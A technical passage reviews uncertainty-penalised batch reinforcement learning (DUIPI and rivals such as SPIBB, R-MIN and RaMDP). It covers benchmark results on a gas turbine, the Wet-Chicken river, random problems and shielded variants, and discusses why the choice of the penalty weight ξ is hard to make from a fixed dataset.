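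| Estimates | States | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 256 | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Observed frequencies | 625 | 0.751 | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Observed frequencies | 1,296 | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Flat prior (α = 1) | 256 | 0.720 | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Flat prior (α = 1) | 625 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.787 | 0.771 |
| Flat prior (α = 1) | 1,296 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.779 |

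Every value of ξ tested, from 0.5 to 5, beat ordinary planning on every grid and with both kinds of estimate. With observed frequencies, the coarse grid gave the worst policy at ξ = 0 and the best at ξ = 5. Values above 5 were not tested and might have done better still.

The reference controller earned 0.53. With 100,000 observations, three learning methods that used the same grids, among them recurrent Q-learning and prioritised sweeping, reached at most 0.745, and three methods based on neural networks earned 0.851 to 0.861. The cautious policy came within 0.006 of the best neural network method with a tenth of the data. This is the cautious method's strongest result on an industrial problem, but it comes from one application, and the researchers chose the best ξ using the same results they report.

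### The Wet-Chicken river

Hans and Udluft tested DUIPI in 2009 on the river benchmark, which they call Wet-Chicken. The boat earns most just above the waterfall. The left bank has no current but the strongest turbulence. The turbulence dies down towards the right bank, but the current becomes too strong to paddle against.

The squares just above the waterfall are like the border of the archery target. On a river ten squares long, a boat that tries to hold its position on the left bank, one square from the edge, goes over with probability 2/7. It survives three tries in a row with probability 36%, and in the model the square then has a very high reward and no danger.

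Hans and Udluft generated fixed numbers of observations by random exploration on rivers with 100 and 400 squares. They ran each learned policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and averaged over 100 trials. They compared their approach only with ordinary planning and the full-covariance method, and could run the latter only on the smaller river. Policies that mix actions did better than deterministic ones in all their experiments.

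Hans and Udluft also looked at the 0.1-quantile, the average reward that nine out of ten learned policies exceed. For the smaller river, they computed 10,000 policies from 40,000 observations each and compared the distributions of their rewards. At ξ = 0.5, DUIPI produced fewer poor policies than ordinary planning and a higher average reward. At ξ = 1, poor policies were rarer still, but the average fell. They acknowledge that DUIPI did worse than the full-covariance method in some of the results.

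DUIPI did badly with few observations and a high ξ. According to Hans and Udluft, the standard deviations then influence the choice of action much more than the Q-values do. Random exploration made this worse. A boat that acts at random spends most of its time near the start, where rewards are low, so the actions with the least uncertainty are the ones that keep it there. Hans and Udluft suggest that more intelligent exploration could help, but a batch learner cannot choose how its data are collected.

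### Judging a policy without running it

The same uncertainty estimates can help to choose between finished policies. Hans asked whether one can tell good policies from bad ones without running them, in work first published in 2011 and described in detail in his thesis. He generated 25 datasets by random exploration and used ordinary planning to compute a policy from each. He ranked the policies once by their average estimated value over all states, and once by the same average after subtracting three standard deviations from each value. He then ran the policies to measure their actual performance, and repeated the whole procedure 400 times for each dataset size.

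On the archery target with 300 observations per dataset, a randomly picked policy earned 0.39 per step. The policy with the highest estimated value earned 0.43, and the one with the highest lower value, which subtracts the standard deviations from the estimate, earned 0.48. Choosing by estimated value worked less well with more data. At 1,000 and 2,000 observations it systematically picked poor policies, because the policies that relied on lucky hits from the border had the most inflated values. On a one-dimensional version of the river, picking at random was better than choosing by estimated value. With 2,000 observations most policies there were close to optimal, but the ones with the highest estimated values were poor. Subtracting the standard deviations fixed the ranking in both problems.

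In the third test, a maze with a trap, the ranking by lower value worked with 300 and 500 observations. With 1,000 and 2,000 it tended to select poor policies, though it did less badly than the ranking by value alone. The shortest route passes right beside the trap. If each pass carries a 5% risk of slipping in, there is a 60% chance that ten recorded passes include no accident. The shortcut then has no risk in the estimated model, and the model's variance hardly reflects the danger. Hans notes that a ξ above 3 would help here but might let the uncertainty dominate when there are fewer observations.

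A learner with 25 datasets would normally do better to pool them and plan once, as Hans himself points out. The experiment matters more for problems with continuous states, where repeated training on the same data can produce policies of very different quality and someone has to choose one.

### Two classes of rivals

None of these studies compared DUIPI with other methods designed for safety. Scholl and colleagues did so in 2022, with 10,000 runs per algorithm on two benchmarks. They sort the methods into two classes. Methods in the first class, including DUIPI, RaMDP and R-MIN, lower the values of uncertain actions. R-MIN assigns the worst possible value to any state-action pair with no more than a chosen number of visits. Methods in the second class, including SPIBB and its variants, leave the values unchanged and limit how far the new policy may move from the baseline.

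In the first benchmark, every run generates a new random problem with 50 states and four actions, each of which can lead to four states. Only reaching a final state earns a reward, so the best policy gets there fastest. The baseline's performance is 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum. After constructing the baseline, the researchers add a second rewarding final state so that the baseline doesn't reveal the solution.

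On these random problems, the penalising methods had the best averages. The restricting methods did better on the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce, but with large datasets DUIPI overtook them on this measure too. DUIPI used ξ = 0.1 here, so its penalty was only a tenth of the standard deviation σQ. It also used the rule against choosing unrecorded state-action pairs, and the published comparison does not separate the effects of the penalty and the rule.

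The second benchmark was the 25-square river from the test of the bounds, with a baseline that takes a random action 10% of the time instead of 20%. This baseline has a value of 29.8, compared with 20.7 for purely random actions and 43.1 for the best policy. DUIPI did poorly, and Scholl and colleagues suspect that it has trouble estimating the variance in this kind of environment. RaMDP had the best average, and the restricting methods again did best in their worst runs.

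Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the strongest restricting method in both problems. It limits how much probability the new policy can add to rarely tried actions, but not how much it can remove. The original SPIBB versions were the weakest restricting methods. Ordinary planning had a lower average than several of the cautious methods, and its worst runs in the river problem were too poor to fit within the plotted range.

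The pattern fits how the two classes work. If a penalising method underestimates the uncertainty of an action, nothing else stops it from choosing that action everywhere. A restricting method that makes the same mistake can move only a limited distance from a working baseline. The same limit lowers its average reward, because it keeps many of the baseline's mistakes.

### Why the river results of 2009 and 2022 differ

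DUIPI performed well on the river benchmark in 2009 but poorly in 2022. The choice of ξ does not explain the difference, because 0.5, which Scholl and colleagues found to be the best value, is also the value that raised the average in 2009.

The choice of comparison methods explains part of the difference in results. In 2009, DUIPI was compared with ordinary planning, which is easy to beat when lucky outcomes are common in the data. The methods it was compared with in 2022 were also cautious, and those that restricted the policy had a good baseline to fall back on. With the random data of 2009, those methods would have fallen back on random behaviour.

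The way the data were collected probably matters more, because DUIPI gets the standard deviation wrong when all successors are worth about the same large amount. In a rough calculation with the same simplifications as in the previous section, 5,000 steps are spread evenly over 25 squares, and each action has five equally likely successors, each worth 29. The correct standard deviation is then zero for every action.

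| Data collection | Visits to the baseline's preferred action | Visits to each other action | DUIPI's σQ, preferred action | DUIPI's σQ, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in 2009 | 40 | 40 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10% random, as in 2022 | 184 | 4 | 1.9 | 11.6 |

With random data, the error is the same for all actions and cancels out when the planner compares them. With the 2022 baseline and ξ = 0.5, each of the four other actions is penalized by 4.8 more than the preferred one, so DUIPI keeps the baseline's choice unless another action looks better by at least that much. That is a large margin for a single change, since the best policy is worth only 13.3 more than the baseline in total. The penalty gap should be smaller on the random problems, because the baseline there starts from a softmax rule, which gives every action some probability and spreads the visits more evenly. The tuned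 ξ was also one fifth as large.

The mistakes in Scholl and colleagues' printed update formula are unlikely to be the cause. If the experiments had also left out the square on R + γV, DUIPI's standard deviation at 5,000 steps would be about 0.4, but the bounds they report for that data size imply 1.9. The experiments therefore seem to have used the correct formula.

The two studies also measure poor performance differently. The 2009 study uses the 0.1-quantile, which does not measure how bad the worst tenth of the policies are, while the 2022 study uses the 1%-CVaR, which averages only the worst 1%. Running DUIPI on one river with both kinds of data and the same competing algorithms would settle the question, but neither study does this.

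### Adding a shield

In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues combined DUIPI and SPIBB with a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before planning. The shield uses the interval model from the previous section and allows an action only if the worst-case probability of reaching the target safely is above 1 − θ. They set θ to 0.2 in three problems and 0.01 in the fourth. If no action in a state qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

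Their version of DUIPI uses Dirichlet estimates and starts from the baseline policy, which they estimate from the data, instead of giving all actions equal probability. This may matter little because, as in the original algorithm, the first update overwrites the starting probabilities, so the baseline affects only the values used in that update.

The shielded version gives forbidden actions a value of minus infinity, so the planner never selects them. This version starts from a shielded baseline, which divides the probability of forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones.

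They ran each method 1,000 times on four problems, with γ = 0.95 and a 10% total failure probability for the intervals:

- Random problems with 50 states, to which they added five traps.
- The Wet-Chicken river, now with a large penalty for going over the waterfall.
- Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid in which the learner has to reach a goal on slippery ice without falling into a hole.
- The large maze with two moving ghosts, based on the game Pacman.

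The shielded methods did consistently better than the unshielded ones on small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the two generally performed similarly on large datasets. The gap was widest in the maze, where even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the unshielded average at every dataset size. In all four problems only dangerous states have a negative reward, so a negative average means that a policy sometimes enters them. The shielded methods stayed above zero on average in three problems. On the random problems, where many actions risk ending in a trap, their average was slightly below zero with little data.

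On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, because the intervals were too wide. If each of the 256 state-action pairs has three possible successors, an interval extends 0.69 to either side of the estimate after ten visits and 0.22 after a hundred. After ten visits, the intervals rule out so little that the planner can do little more than avoid danger. Galesloot and colleagues also found that the shielded baseline sometimes performed worse with more data, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold.

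The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it uses information that plain DUIPI and SPIBB lack about which states are dangerous and which transitions are possible. Engineers often have this information, and the experiments suggest that it is worth using. The experiments provide less evidence about the variance penalty. They did not include ordinary planning, and DUIPI's weight on the standard deviation was only 0.05 on the river and 0.1 on the random problems, so most of the caution there must have come from the shield.

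It is also unclear how random the river data were. The baseline's setting of 0.05 means 95% random actions under the printed formula, but 5% under the convention that Scholl and colleagues use.

### Choosing ξ without seeing the results

The best ξ in these experiments varied by a factor of a hundred:

| Problem | Best or chosen ξ |
|---|---|
| Archery, random moves, 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Archery, random moves, 2,500 steps | 1 to 2 |
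| Archery, exact moves, 2,500 steps | 3 to 4 |
| Gas turbine, 256 states, observed frequencies | 5 |
| Random problems, 2022 and 2026 | 0.1 |
| River, 2022 | 0.5 |
| River, 2026 | 0.05 |
| Frozen Lake and maze, 2026 | 1 |

In the archery and turbine studies, Schneegass and colleagues report the true reward for every ξ, so a reader can pick the best one afterwards. Scholl and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each algorithm and kept the one that performed best on the benchmark. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't choose settings in either way, because both require running the candidate policies on the real system. The published scores therefore show what each method can achieve with a well-chosen setting, and such a user will probably get lower scores.

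ξ could instead be derived from the required confidence, which gives 2.33 for 99%. On the archery target with 500 steps and random moves, the resulting policy would earn between 0.10 and 0.22, the results for ξ = 3 and ξ = 2. Ordinary planning earns 0.17 there, and the policy with ξ = 1 earns 0.25. On the turbine, ξ = 2.33 would work well.

Ranking candidate policies by their lower value, as Hans did, would not solve the problem either. If the candidates come from the same data but different values of ξ, a ranking that subtracts three standard deviations will tend to favour the policy planned with ξ close to 3. The learner could avoid this by holding back part of the data for the ranking, but that would leave fewer records for planning when they are already scarce.

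Some competing algorithms are easier to tune than DUIPI. In the 2022 grid search, SPIBB did best with a threshold of ten visits on the random problems and seven on the river problem, while R-MIN did best with three on both. The best value of RaMDP's penalty weight κ changed from 0.05 to 2, partly because κ depends on the size of the rewards. DUIPI's ξ is a number of standard deviations, so it should not depend on the reward scale, but its best value still differed by a factor of five.

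A small ξ was the safest choice in the early studies. At ξ = 0.5, the full-covariance method beat ordinary planning in all 14 settings of the archery and turbine experiments, and DUIPI raised average performance in the 2009 river experiment. But the archery and river data came from random exploration, whereas a plant's records usually come from a controller that rarely varies its actions. With data like that, as in the 2022 river experiment, DUIPI at ξ = 0.5 performed poorly compared with the other methods.
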